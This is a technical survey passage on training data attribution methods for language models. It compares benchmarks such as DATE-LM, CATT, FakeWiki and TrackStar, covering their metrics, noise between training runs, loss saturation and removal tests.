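The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the recorded outputs across all the subsets, averaged over the queries.

For example, suppose a method gives four training examples, A to D, the scores 3, 1, 0 and −1. Its predictions are 4 for the subset AB, 3 for AC, 0 for BD and −1 for CD. If the retrained models support the answer most after training on AC, then AB, BD and CD, the method puts only AB and AC in the wrong order, and its correlation is 0.8.

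Because the subsets don't depend on any method's ranking, the LDS can reveal when a method has ranked an influential example near the bottom. It also tests whether a method identifies examples that make the answer less likely. Once researchers have trained the models, they can reuse them to evaluate any number of methods, whereas a removal test needs new training runs for each method.

The main drawback is the number of models that must be trained. *TRAK* recommends between 100 and 500. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets and trains several models on each. Jiao and colleagues say this approach is infeasible for larger language models, which is one reason they built DATE-LM around practical tasks.

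The factual task is small enough to compute the LDS, though. Judging by the training times in DATE-LM, fine-tuning on half of the 5,473 examples should take about one GPU hour for a 1B model and six for the 8B model. With 100 subsets and five runs on each, the total would be about 500 GPU hours for a 1B model and 3,000 for the 8B model.

The LDS also assumes that the effects of examples add up, which is often false when examples are redundant. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that examples can combine in different ways and still have the same individual scores. Suppose two corrupted examples about Italy have equal scores for the Ferrero answer. Deleting one removes the false answer if the model needs both, but changes nothing if either one is enough to teach the substitution. The scores are the same in both cases, so an engineer can't use them to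 decide which examples to delete.

### Noise between training runs

DATE-LM's search for unsafe examples suggests how much chance in training can change a model's answers. The 8B model gave a fully unsafe response to 60% of harmful prompts when its training data included all the unsafe examples from one data set. When Jiao and colleagues deleted the 30 examples that Rep-Sim ranked highest and retrained the model, the rate rose to 74%. Rep-Sim's ranking was almost perfect on this data set, so nearly all of the 30 must have been unsafe, and deleting them should have lowered the rate.

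Chance is the most likely explanation. If chance can move a rate by 14 points in this test, many of the differences between methods in the factual removal test could be noise too. Adding more queries wouldn't solve the problem, because all queries share the same training run and their errors are therefore correlated (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026, *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*).

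They studied how this noise affects the LDS. For each query, they compared the variance between runs on the same subset with the variance between subsets once the noise is averaged out. Dividing the first variance by the second gives a noise-to-signal ratio λ. If researchers average R runs per subset, the correlation they observe is

observed correlation = true correlation / √(1 + λ/R).

Even a perfect method would therefore score below 1. The table shows the ratios Vary and colleagues measured and the scores this formula gives for a perfect method. The formula applies to ordinary correlation, but rank correlation behaves similarly.

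| Model and data | λ | Perfect score, 1 run per subset | Perfect score, 5 runs per subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, image classification | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2 small, Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, questions paired with sentences | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The two language models are less noisy than the image classifier, perhaps because they were fine-tuned from a fixed pretrained model while the classifier was trained from scratch. DATE-LM's models also start from fixed pretrained parameters, so their ratio may be closer to those of the language models. However, these ratios are for random halves of the data. Deleting a few examples usually changes a model much less, so the same amount of noise hides more of the effect.

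Noise explains little of the error in current methods on GPT-2. EK-FAC, averaged over ten models, had an LDS of 0.464 with five runs per subset. Correcting for noise would raise this only to about 0.48.

To get reliable reference values, Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 image classifiers and 8,000 copies of each language model. They then looked for ways to reach the same accuracy with fewer runs. With at least two runs per subset, researchers can estimate the noise from the differences between runs on the same subset and subtract it from the variance of the outputs. With two runs per subset, this correction reproduced the usual five-run score using two to five times fewer training runs in total.

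They also corrected an error from using a limited number of subsets. On the image classifier, using 32 subsets with this correction was as accurate as using 96 without it. If the noise correction worked as well on DATE-LM's factual task, two runs on each of 100 subsets would take about 200 GPU hours instead of 500 for a 1B model.

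## Why do methods that win on one benchmark lose on another?

BM25 finds more supporting examples than the gradient-based methods on FTRACE's real facts, but fewer than nearly all of them on DATE-LM's corrupted facts. We can't tell from these scores what reverses the ranking, because the benchmarks differ in too many ways. FTRACE's supporting sentences name the subject of the query, while DATE-LM's are about other subjects. FTRACE's facts are true and may have appeared in a model's pretraining data, whereas DATE-LM's planted answers are false. DATE-LM also mixes in correct examples that resemble the corrupted ones, and it uses short prompts where FTRACE uses Wikipedia sentences.

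Yu and colleagues built CATT to change such properties one at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented facts, so the model could have learned each fact only from the documents that state it.

### CATT's two tasks

In the first task, function bindings, the model learns functions that each return one fixed value. For each fact, the researchers add two new tokens to the vocabulary, one for the function (such as f2) and one for its value (such as v2). Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials, test suites and cheat sheets, at 109 to 170 words each. A typical query is "The output of f2(67) is". The documents about f2 never contain the words "the output of" or an input between 1 and 100, so the model can't answer by recalling a sentence.

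In the other task, routing rules, an imaginary depot sends each item to one of two queues, Cedar or Birch. Every category of item has four properties, one of which determines the queue. For example, a suitcase goes to Birch if it has a red strap and to Cedar if it doesn't, whether or not it is torn, locked or heavy. Each document lists eight worked cases and then states the rule. The query uses a new noun, such as "valise", and a combination of properties that no document contains.

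The researchers vary the number of documents per fact (N) from 1 to 50 and the number of facts from 25 to 100. For function bindings, they can also add one distractor per document, such as "The output of g2(41) is v2", which has the query's wording and answer but is about a different function. For each combination, they train three models that differ only in the order of the training data.

The models learned most of the facts. Without distractors, they answered every test question about functions correctly when each fact had at least five documents. With distractors, average accuracy was between 78% and 99%. For routing rules, accuracy rose from 69% with three documents per fact to 96% with 50. Guessing would give 50%.

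### What lowers recall

The table shows Recall@N with 50 facts, using each method's standard score. A random ranking would score 0.01 or 0.02. TRAK appears twice because Yu and colleagues ran it once with gradients compressed to 4,000 numbers (its published setting) and once with gradients compressed to 126,976.

| Method | Functions, N = 1 | Functions, N = 50 | With distractors, N = 1 | With distractors, N = 50 | Routing, N = 3 | Routing, N = 50 |
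|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rep-Sim | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Grad-Sim | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| TRAK (4,000) | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| TRAK (126,976) | 0.97 | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

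BM25 does well because the names are distinctive. The token f2 appears in the query and in every document about f2, but not in the distractors. In the routing task, each rule has its own property words, which the query repeats.

Grad-Sim was the most reliable method on DATE-LM, but on CATT it finds at most 13% of the supporting documents. Rep-Sim also does much worse on CATT than on DATE-LM. It compares only the last tokens, which makes sense when the query and the training examples are sentences of the same form, but a CATT document may end in a table or a line of code. The distractors end like the query, and Rep-Sim almost always ranked them above the real sources.

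More documents per fact lowered the recall of both TRAK and EK-FAC. Much of TRAK's drop comes from compression, since the version with longer gradients still found half of the documents when there were 50 per fact. Some of the drop may be correct behavior for a measure of influence, because each of 50 redundant documents has little effect on its own.

The comparison also varies the number of passes through the documents. Every model without distractors trained for about 1,000 steps, so it went through the documents 200 times at N = 1 and only four times at N = 50. The lower recall could come from having more documents, from fewer passes through each one, or from both.

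The number of facts usually mattered less, but on function bindings with ten documents per fact, EK-FAC's recall was 0.62 with 25 facts, 0.67 with 50 and 0.22 with 100.

The most obvious difference between FTRACE and DATE-LM is whether the supporting examples share a name with the query. CATT doesn't vary this property. Its supporting examples always share either a name or a set of unusual words with the query. Its standard scores therefore reproduce BM25's win on FTRACE but can't explain BM25's loss on DATE-LM. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that future benchmarks need facts that can't be traced through shared words.

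### How a document's evidence gets lost

To see why gradient-based methods miss documents that BM25 finds easily, Yu and colleagues split each document's score into token scores. Since a document's loss is an average over its tokens, so is its gradient. For Grad-Dot, the score of a document d with T tokens is

score(d, q) = (1/T) Σ g_q · g_t,

where g_q is the query's gradient and g_t is the gradient from token t. EK-FAC's score splits in the same way, with the inverse curvature between the two gradients. A token score doesn't predict exactly what would happen if someone deleted the token, because the model's state at each token also reflects the words before it.

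In a tutorial about f2, only a few tokens express the fact. The rest are headings, example inputs and connecting prose, which have little to do with the query but still contribute to the average.

Suppose a document has 240 tokens, ten of which carry the fact and score 3 each. The other 230 have random scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The document's average score is about 30/240, or 0.13. Averages for unrelated documents center on 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. In a set of 2,500 documents, 50 of which support the fact, roughly 60 unrelated documents would outrank a typical supporting one.

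The ordinary loss makes this worse by shrinking the scores of the tokens that matter. This loss, −log p, is also known as cross-entropy. To turn its raw output scores into probabilities, a model raises e to the power of each one and divides by the total. Suppose only three tokens are possible and the model gives v2 a probability of 0.99, v5 0.006 and v9 0.004. When the correct token is v2, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the three raw scores is

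(−0.01, 0.006, 0.004).

Each entry is the predicted probability minus the correct one. The alternative that Yu and colleagues recommend is the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), which has the gradient

(−1, 0.6, 0.4).

The cross-entropy gradient points in the same direction as the log-odds gradient but is scaled down by 1 − p, the factor that also appears in TRAK. Here that factor is 0.01. With respect to the raw scores, the length of the log-odds gradient is between 1 and 1.42, however confident the model is.

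The saturation problem also occurs within a single document, because each token has its own probability p and the factor 1 − p weights its gradient accordingly. An irrelevant word that the model gave a probability of 0.1 keeps 90% of its gradient, while an answer token at 0.99 keeps 1%. The tokens that state the fact often have some of the highest probabilities in the document, probably because the model has learned the fact and because later mentions of a value are easy to predict once the document has given it.

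TRAK's log-odds gradients avoid this, but its weight of 1 − p, averaged over a document's tokens, brings back much of the problem. The models had nearly memorized the real documents, which therefore had weights of 0.007 to 0.009. The models predicted the distractors less well, so these had weights of 0.17 to 0.20 and counted about 20 to 30 times as much as the real sources. Removing this weight raised standard TRAK's average recall with distractors from zero to 0.24.

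### Two repairs

Yu and colleagues tested two changes to the scores. One replaces cross-entropy gradients with log-odds gradients. The other averages a document's ten highest token scores instead of all of them. In the simplified example above, the top-ten average would be at least 3 for a supporting document and about 2.1 for an unrelated one, with very little variation, so the supporting documents would nearly always rank first.

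For one model trained with distractors at N = 50, Grad-Dot's recall was 0.01 with the standard cross-entropy score. Keeping only the top ten tokens raised it to 0.30, switching to log-odds raised it to 0.35, and doing both raised it to 1.00. Keeping only the top ten tokens helped more with log-odds because the ten highest-scoring tokens under cross-entropy are often the wrong ones.

That model is a favorable case for the separate repairs. The table gives recall averaged over different values of N.

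| Task and method | Standard | Top ten tokens | Log-odds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions, Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Functions, EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| With distractors, Grad-Dot | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.99 |
| With distractors, EK-FAC | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 1.00 |
| Routing, Grad-Dot | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| Routing, EK-FAC | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.48 | 0.55 |

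Log-odds alone fails with distractors mostly because the distractors are short, with about 12 tokens each compared with about 240 in a real document. If each mention of v2 scores 1 and everything else scores 0, a distractor with one mention averages 1/12, or 0.08, while a real document with six mentions averages 6/240, or 0.03. Summing the token scores instead gives 1 and 6, which ranks the real document first. When Yu and colleagues used sums of log-odds scores, recall rose from 0.05 to 0.85 for Grad-Dot and from 0.18 to 0.99 for EK-FAC. In DATE-LM, all the examples are short, so neither length nor irrelevant text should matter as much.

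The repairs don't work for every method. TrackStar, which Chang and colleagues used on pretraining data, reached a recall of only 0.13 with distractors even after both changes. It divides each document's score by the length of the document's adjusted gradient. This may again favor short texts, but the researchers haven't checked.

### Do the repaired scores find the fact or its answer?

Simple token matching could also explain the perfect scores on function bindings. Each function has its own value, so without distractors the token v2 appears only in documents about f2. A rule that picks every document containing the query's answer would have a recall of 1.00 without using the model. With distractors, half of the documents containing v2 are distractors, but each mentions it once and the real documents mention it several times, so counting mentions would probably still separate them.

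The token scores are consistent with this explanation. Under log-odds, answer tokens were 5 to 11 times as common among a document's ten highest-scoring tokens as in the document as a whole. No other type of token, including the function's name, was more than 1.4 times as common. The repaired methods do worst on the routing task, where every document contains both "Cedar" and "Birch" and matching the answer therefore doesn't help identify the source.

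The methods may still respond to the function, since the gradient at an answer token also depends on the words before it. But neither the published scores nor DATE-LM's include a same-answer control. Giving several functions the same value would directly test whether the methods can tell them apart.

### The repairs on real facts

Retraining gives stronger evidence that the log-odds change is useful. Yu and colleagues took 50 real facts from FTRACE-TREx and deleted 11,522 examples per method. They then trained eight new models for each version of the gradient-based methods, and three each for BM25's choices and the labelled supporting examples. They compared the results with models retrained on the full data, a control that the TRAK paper and DATE-LM lacked. These control models got only 86% of the 50 facts right, although the original model had answered all of them correctly. This 14-point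 loss from retraining alone is larger than the falls the TRAK paper reported, which were 10% after deleting BM25's choices and 12% after deleting all the labelled examples.

The table shows how many points accuracy fell below the control.

| Deleted examples | Standard score | Log-odds | Log-odds, top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK's choices | 8 | 40 | not available |
| EK-FAC's choices | 30 | 44 | 46 |
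| Grad-Dot's choices | 7 | 22 | 23 |
| BM25's choices | 15 | not applicable | not applicable |
| All labelled supporting examples | 9 | not applicable | not applicable |

Log-odds gradients helped all three methods and made TRAK's effect 4.9 times as large before rounding. Keeping only the top tokens made little difference, perhaps because these examples are single sentences with less irrelevant text.

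Deleting influential examples could damage a model's general knowledge, so the researchers also tested other facts. With log-odds scores, accuracy on other facts that share a relation with the 50 chosen facts, such as which instrument a person plays, fell by 8 to 15 points. Accuracy on facts with different relations changed by at most 4 points. The deleted examples evidently included some that teach the usual answers to a type of question, but the damage to the 50 chosen facts was about three times as large.

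BM25 found far more of the labelled supporting examples than any of these rankings did, so results differ between benchmarks partly because some score methods on finding examples that support a fact and others on finding examples that influence the model.

Yu and colleagues name several limits of their work. They trace only one-token answers, and each model learns a single task. An engineer would also have to choose how many tokens to keep without right answers to check against, and the best number was higher for routing rules than for functions. After training, one model from each task scored 16 to 30 points lower than the original Qwen model on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Attribution may behave differently in a model that has kept its abilities.

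### FakeWiki

CATT changes the training set, whereas FakeWiki, the benchmark from the DataDignity paper, keeps it fixed and changes the question. Li and colleagues had three language models write encyclopedia articles of up to 500 words about things that don't exist. After removing near-duplicates and any article whose title another model judged to be real, they had 3,537 articles. For each article, they generated five questions with answers of at most five words.

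Each article also has three kinds of variant:

- Paraphrases state the same facts in different words.
- Camouflaged articles are about an unrelated topic but contain the five answers in disguise, for instance in a footnote or a mild pun.
- Anti-documents, the look-alikes that text encoders struggle with, keep the topic but not the answers.

Paraphrases and camouflaged articles count as correct sources, but anti-documents don't. The researchers trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on all of this text but not on the questions. They then asked the models each question plainly and in four altered forms: with many content words replaced, inside a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, and phrased indirectly, which may require several steps to answer.

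They compared two methods of their own with eleven retrieval baselines, none of which was BM25 or a gradient-based method. SteerFuse combines the target model's representations with a text encoder, and ScoringModel is a small network trained to recognize sources. The table shows the percentage of questions with at least one correct source in the top ten, averaged over the nine models. The baseline column uses the best baseline for each model and question type.

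| Question | Best baseline | SteerFuse | ScoringModel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Words replaced | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Irrelevant text added | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

In an abstract on Microsoft's website, Li and colleagues report a baseline average of 35.0 across seven baselines instead of eleven. The figure for ScoringModel is unchanged.

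ScoringModel takes a vector for the model's response and a vector for a document, either from the target model's hidden states, from a text encoder, or from both. It maps them into a shared space and scores the pair by

s(r, D) = cos(f(r), f(D)) / 0.05,

where f is the trained network. For each response, training lowers

−log [exp s(r, D⁺) / (exp s(r, D⁺) + Σ exp s(r, D⁻))],

where D⁺ is a correct source and the sum covers a set of wrong documents. Dividing by 0.05 magnifies small differences. If the correct source has a cosine of 0.80 and one wrong document has 0.70, their scores are 16 and 14, and the fraction inside the logarithm is already 0.88. The wrong documents include anti-documents, so the network has to learn more than the topic.

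Li and colleagues trained the network on plain questions covering 80% of the articles and tested it on the remaining 20%. It beat the best baseline in 41 of 45 combinations of model and question type. This kind of training requires thousands of responses with known sources, which an auditor of an ordinary model wouldn't have.

The size of the improvement is uncertain. Li and colleagues report the largest gains for Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and suggest that larger models contain more recoverable information about sources. But Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size, gained less than a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The baselines are also unusually weak on the four models with the largest gains. One text encoder, given a plain question and the model's answer, found a source for 29% to 41% of the questions on those four models and 61% to 77% on the other five, although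 the questions and articles were the same. Differences in the models' answers could explain this gap, but so could a difference in how the researchers ran the baselines.

Recall@10 is also a weak test of whether a method can reject anti-documents. A method that matches only the topic could rank an anti-document first and still get full credit if the real article came second. Recall@1 is stricter because it counts only the top result. On plain questions to Llama-3.1-8B, ScoringModel scored 76.7% on Recall@10 and 56.2% on Recall@1, while the best baseline scored 8.5% on Recall@1.

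FakeWiki measures support, and its labels are weak evidence of influence. Li and colleagues don't report how often the models answered correctly, so some of the traced answers may be guesses. A camouflaged article counts as a source even though a model could hardly learn the answer from a pun about something else. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused a response.

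### What corrupted and invented facts control

Invented facts and corrupted facts both make it unlikely that pretraining supplied the traced answer. They differ in most other respects.

| | Corrupted facts (DATE-LM) | Invented facts (CATT and FakeWiki) |
|---|---|---|
| Did the model know a different answer? | Often | No |
| Does a training text state the traced fact? | Not by design | Yes |
| Do the sources share names or rare words with the query? | Mostly only the answer | Usually |
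| What are the look-alikes? | True statements about the same entity | Statements about another function, or articles without the answer |

Only corrupted facts conflict with what the model already knows. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (*In Praise of Stubbornness*, 2025) measured the effect of such conflicts using CounterFact, the source of DATE-LM's prompts. They trained GPT-2 and GPT-J models on 2,000 facts and then on 1,000 new ones, which either contradicted what the model knew or were about invented people, as in "Sylvan Myrthil's mother tongue is Sylvan".

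With all parameters trained, the models needed twice as many passes to learn the contradicting facts. With LoRA and fixed settings, the models struggled to learn them at all. The contradicting facts also destroyed much of the models' unrelated knowledge, while the invented ones mostly left it intact. The damage in CATT shows that invented facts can also do harm, at least with many passes and a learning rate 40 times as high as DATE-LM's.

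The corrupted facts in DATE-LM probably conflict with what some models have already learned more than with what others have. Without training on the 20 entities, Pythia-1B answered 24% of the held-out prompts correctly and the 8B Llama model answered 86%. Many corrupted examples may therefore have contradicted nothing Pythia had learned, which makes them closer to invented facts. Yet the 8B model, which should have had the most conflict, adopted the planted answers most often. Having learned the true answer may make a single false statement harder for a model to learn, but the model also needs the true answer to apply the substitution to new prompts.

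Conflict may also help explain why gradient-based methods do well on DATE-LM. In the simplified case where the model gives the true and planted answers a probability of ½ each, multiplying the Ferrero query's errors by those of different training examples gives:

| Training example | Product of errors |
|---|---|
| Italy changed to Canada | ½ |
| Australia changed to Canada | ¼ |
| Italy left as Italy | −½ |

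If the model's representations of the prompts are equally similar, a gradient-based method ranks these examples in the right order. Matching the answer can't separate the first two rows, and matching the topic can't separate the first from the third. This extra information is available only because the model has a true answer to suppress. In CATT's function task, no document gives f2 a different value, so the task has no equivalent of the third row.

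Earlier tests favored word matching. Jiao and colleagues' corrupted facts favor different methods, so it isn't quite accurate to call the setting "unbiased," as they do. Removing the shared names takes away BM25's best evidence, and pairing every true answer with one fixed false answer gives gradients a signal they wouldn't have with invented facts.

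## Does fact tracing work on a pretraining corpus?

DATE-LM's fine-tuning set has 5,473 examples, whereas OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, was trained on about 3.2 billion documents (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, *OLMoTrace*, 2025). Most of the conditions that a corrupted-fact test needs are missing at this scale. Nobody has labelled the documents that state a given fact. A common fact appears in thousands of documents, so deleting one of them changes almost nothing. The model learns gradually, and by the end of training its gradients may show little trace of facts it learned early. Corrupting some facts and retraining a large model for each experiment would also be too expensive.

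Even scoring the documents takes a great deal of computation. *Quantifying the Agreement Between Data-Influence and Data-Similarity to Understand LLM Behavior* (Anders, Da Silva Gameiro and colleagues, 2026) used EK-FAC on a model with 1 billion parameters. Scoring 100,000 documents for one prompt took about an hour on 16 V100 GPUs. The researchers estimate that scoring 1 billion documents for 1,000 prompts would take about 20 days on 1,024 newer H200 GPUs. This seems far too low, since the measured time and their other assumptions give about 2,000 days.

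### How TrackStar ranks 365 million passages

Chang and colleagues reduced this cost by computing each passage's gradient once and storing a compressed version for all later queries. They pretrained models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on C4, a collection of web text with about 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, processes the gradient of each passage and each query in four steps:

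1. Divide each number in the gradient by √V, where V is the optimizer's running average of that parameter's squared gradients. LESS uses a similar correction.
2. Compress the result to 65,536 numbers with a random projection P.
3. Apply a curvature correction, R, which shrinks directions that many gradients share.
4. Divide the result by its length.

The first three steps turn the gradient g into

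G = R^(−1/2) P (g / √V),

and the score is the cosine between G for the passage and G for the query. At four bytes per number, the full gradients of the 8B model would fill more than 11 million terabytes. The compressed ones take 87.

The third step is the main addition to earlier methods. All the queries about a relation use the same template, such as "is located in the following country", so passages that merely resemble the template can rank highly for all of them. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues estimate R partly from the queries:

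R = λR_queries + (1 − λ)R_training,

with λ = 0.99 for C4.

For example, suppose a compressed gradient has only two numbers, one for the template and one for a particular fact. The query's gradient is (3, 1), passage A's is (1, 0) and passage B's is (0, 1). Before the correction, the cosine with the query is 0.95 for A and 0.32 for B, so the passage that matches only the template ranks first. If the squares of the two numbers average 9 and 0.1 over all queries, the correction divides the first number by 3 and the second by 0.32. The query becomes roughly (1, 3.2), and the cosines change to 0.30 for A and 0.95 for B.

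### Finding support and changing the answer

The study traces the correct answers to 5,415 prompts, such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". It uses two tests.

The first checks whether a method finds text that states the fact. Chang and colleagues ran it on 19.6 million labelled Wikipedia sentences, with an average of 2.5 supporting sentences per fact, and then on all of C4. C4 has no labels, so they used another language model to judge whether each retrieved passage supports the fact.

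The second test measures a retrieved passage's influence by training the model on it for one extra step, which the researchers call a tail-patch step. They average the resulting change in the correct answer's probability over the ten highest-ranked passages for each query. The table shows the results for the 8B model. Gecko is a text encoder, and "gradient cosine" is TrackStar without R.

| Method | Wikipedia MRR | Wikipedia Recall@10 | Wikipedia change | C4 MRR | C4 Recall@10 | C4 change |
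|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 0.773 | +0.41% | 0.641 | 0.889 | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.620 | 0.794 | +0.31% | 0.601 | 0.808 | +0.54% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.300 | 0.413 | +0.71% | 0.261 | 0.451 | +1.95% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 0.496 | +0.90% | 0.346 | 0.581 | +2.11% |

BM25 found a supporting passage in C4 for 89% of the facts, and TrackStar found one for 58%. But a training step on the passages TrackStar chose raised the probability of the correct answer 2.5 times as much as a step on BM25's. So the method that is better at finding passages that support a fact is worse at finding those that influence the model, in a pretraining corpus as on FTRACE's real facts.

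Cosine similarity again worked better than the dot product. On the Wikipedia sentences, dividing by gradient length raised the MRR of a plain gradient method from 0.064 to 0.266. On C4, the version without this step returned almost only long, irrelevant passages, and training on them raised the correct answer's probability by only 0.04%. DATE-LM found a similar gap between Grad-Sim (cosine) and Grad-Dot (dot product) on its 8B model.

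The results also confirm that small candidate sets make a method look better. TRAK's MRR was 0.401 with about 300 distractors per query and 0.001 on all 19.6 million sentences.

Replacing the ordinary loss with log-odds helped in small tests but may not help on a pretraining corpus. Yu and colleagues improved several methods on CATT this way, but Chang and colleagues got their best results with the ordinary loss. Saturation may explain the difference. The average of 1 − p was below 0.01 for CATT's documents but between 0.6 and 1 for the Wikipedia sentences, which therefore had much less saturation for log-odds to correct.

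### What one extra step measures

The second test gives gradient-based methods an advantage, since a gradient dot product estimates the effect of one training step. It also measures what the finished model can still learn from a passage, which may differ from what it learned during pretraining. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, point out that data may add little once a model has learned from it. This could partly explain why the labelled supporting sentences had less effect than TrackStar's choices.

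A passage might also raise the answer's probability just by repeating the answer. In C4, 62% of TrackStar's top passages contain at least part of it. Training on random passages that contain the answer would show how large this effect is, but the comparison doesn't include this control.

Other researchers have changed the test, so their scores aren't comparable with these. For instance, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) takes one step on the 128 highest-ranked examples together.

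### Larger models and the passages behind their answers

TrackStar's MRR rose with model size and with the number of training tokens. BM25's ranking doesn't depend on the model, so its lead shrank. Chang and colleagues conclude that better models rely more on passages that state a fact. However, the researchers trace the correct answer even when the model would give a different one, and larger models get more answers right (32% for the 8B model and 16% for the smallest). The trend may partly reflect this difference in accuracy. Even for the 8B model, BM25's MRR on C4 was nearly twice TrackStar's.

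TrackStar's results also depend on how often a fact appears in C4. For facts whose two entities appear together in 100 to 1,000 passages, close to 40% of its top passages state the fact, and another 40% match at least part of one entity's name. Partial matches are more common for rarer facts, which models also recall less well (*NanoKnow*, 2026). For the most common facts, the share of passages that state the fact falls again. Chang and colleagues suspect saturation and badly formed queries, such as one about the country where "City" is located.

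Some of the other passages provide indirect evidence. The top passage for the native language of Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema says that he was born in Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess. Others are irrelevant, such as the top passage for the city where Cadillac was formed, which advertises a podcast about games and comics.

The researchers also traced the 8B model's wrong answers to 1,592 prompts. For 28.5% of these, at least one of the top ten passages supported the model's answer, but many of these answers were actually correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, but the data set listed only "comedian". Most of the passages matched the query only partly, which suggests that the model was guessing from associations.

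If so, many factual errors in pretrained models have no document that states them. That would be a reason to test errors that come from a pattern across many examples, as DATE-LM does. But the evidence is limited because TrackStar also found no supporting passage for 42% of the correct answers, so it may have missed some documents that state the errors.

### Removing the text before pretraining

Removal tests are possible with smaller models. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, pretrained GPT-2-style models on 4.8 billion tokens of Wikipedia, with and without the text that supports the facts the full model had learned. To remove that text, they deleted every sentence that mentions both entities in one of those facts. If an entity had fewer than 30,000 mentions, they also deleted the sentences that mention it without the other.

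Accuracy on 3,221 facts with enough support in Wikipedia fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The filtered model lost 261 facts that the full model knew, so it must have gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute such gains to reduced competition between answers. Without text about Warsaw, for instance, the model is less likely to confuse it with Prague. The gains, and some of the 261 losses, may also be due to chance, because the researchers trained each model once and gave the two models their data in different orders.

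A similar experiment on grammar used a model trained on 5.6 billion tokens of other text. Removing sentences that used words such as "anymore" in their proper negative context lowered accuracy on that construction by 32 points. Facts seem harder to remove by deleting their obvious sources, as the fine-tuning experiments on FTRACE also suggested.

The researchers then tested whether attribution methods could find the deleted sentences for the 261 lost facts. At best, 26% of a method's top ten sentences mentioned both entities. Of the top ten sentences from K-FAC, a simpler version of EK-FAC, 66% mentioned only one. Tracing facts isn't necessarily easier in larger models. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which supporting documents reached EK-FAC's top 500 in only 30% to 55% of cases.

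About 22% of K-FAC's top sentences were fragments without a main verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to dividing by gradient length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. Their explanation fits the suspicion that the same step hurt TrackStar on CATT. The division keeps long passages from dominating the ranking, but it can rank short fragments too high.

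*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) has a stronger design for removal tests, though it studies grammar rather than facts. It compares removing 60,000 influential sentences with removing sentences chosen by BM25 and with removing random sentences matched for length and word frequency. The same controls would help fact-tracing studies separate the effect of losing a fact's sources from the effect of retraining.

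### Exact matches in the full training data

OLMoTrace searches all 4.6 trillion tokens of a model's training data for exact copies of phrases in the model's answer, without estimating influence. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find a phrase, it repeatedly halves the part of the list left to search, so doubling the corpus adds only about one step.

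The system finds the longest match starting at each point in the answer and keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25. For answers averaging 458 tokens, this took about 4.5 seconds on a machine without GPUs.

A match proves that the words were in the training data. If the model says the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user can open a matching document and judge whether its source is reliable. But the model might have given the same answer without that document, or learned the fact from text with different wording. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat matches as causes of the answer, or even as supporting evidence.

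An influential document may also share no phrase with the answer. In the Ferrero case, an exact search might find other prompts containing "life ended in", but it wouldn't pick out the corrupted example about caciocavallo. The index is more useful for showing that a particular sentence never appears word for word in the corpus, which a gradient score can't do.

A text search could also produce a shortlist for a gradient-based method to reorder. Anders and colleagues recommend this combination after comparing BM25 with EK-FAC on 100,000 documents and 100 prompts. For a 1B OLMo model, the two methods' top 100 documents overlapped by 11%, compared with 0.1% for unrelated rankings.

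In their results, BM25's top 20,000 documents, a fifth of the collection, included only about 65% of EK-FAC's top 100. The missing documents share few words with the answer, so a BM25 shortlist would discard many of the documents that a gradient-based method is most useful for finding.

### Training on the answer

*Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* reverses the usual calculation. Its method, DABGO, makes two copies of a model and takes ten training steps on each, one set making the traced output more likely and the other making it less likely. It then ranks the training texts by how much their loss differs between the two copies. For one small step in each direction, the difference for training text z and output q is approximately

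2η |g_z · F⁻¹ g_q|,

where η is the step size and F is an estimate of the curvature. This is the influence function's score without its sign, so DABGO can't tell whether a text made the output more or less likely.

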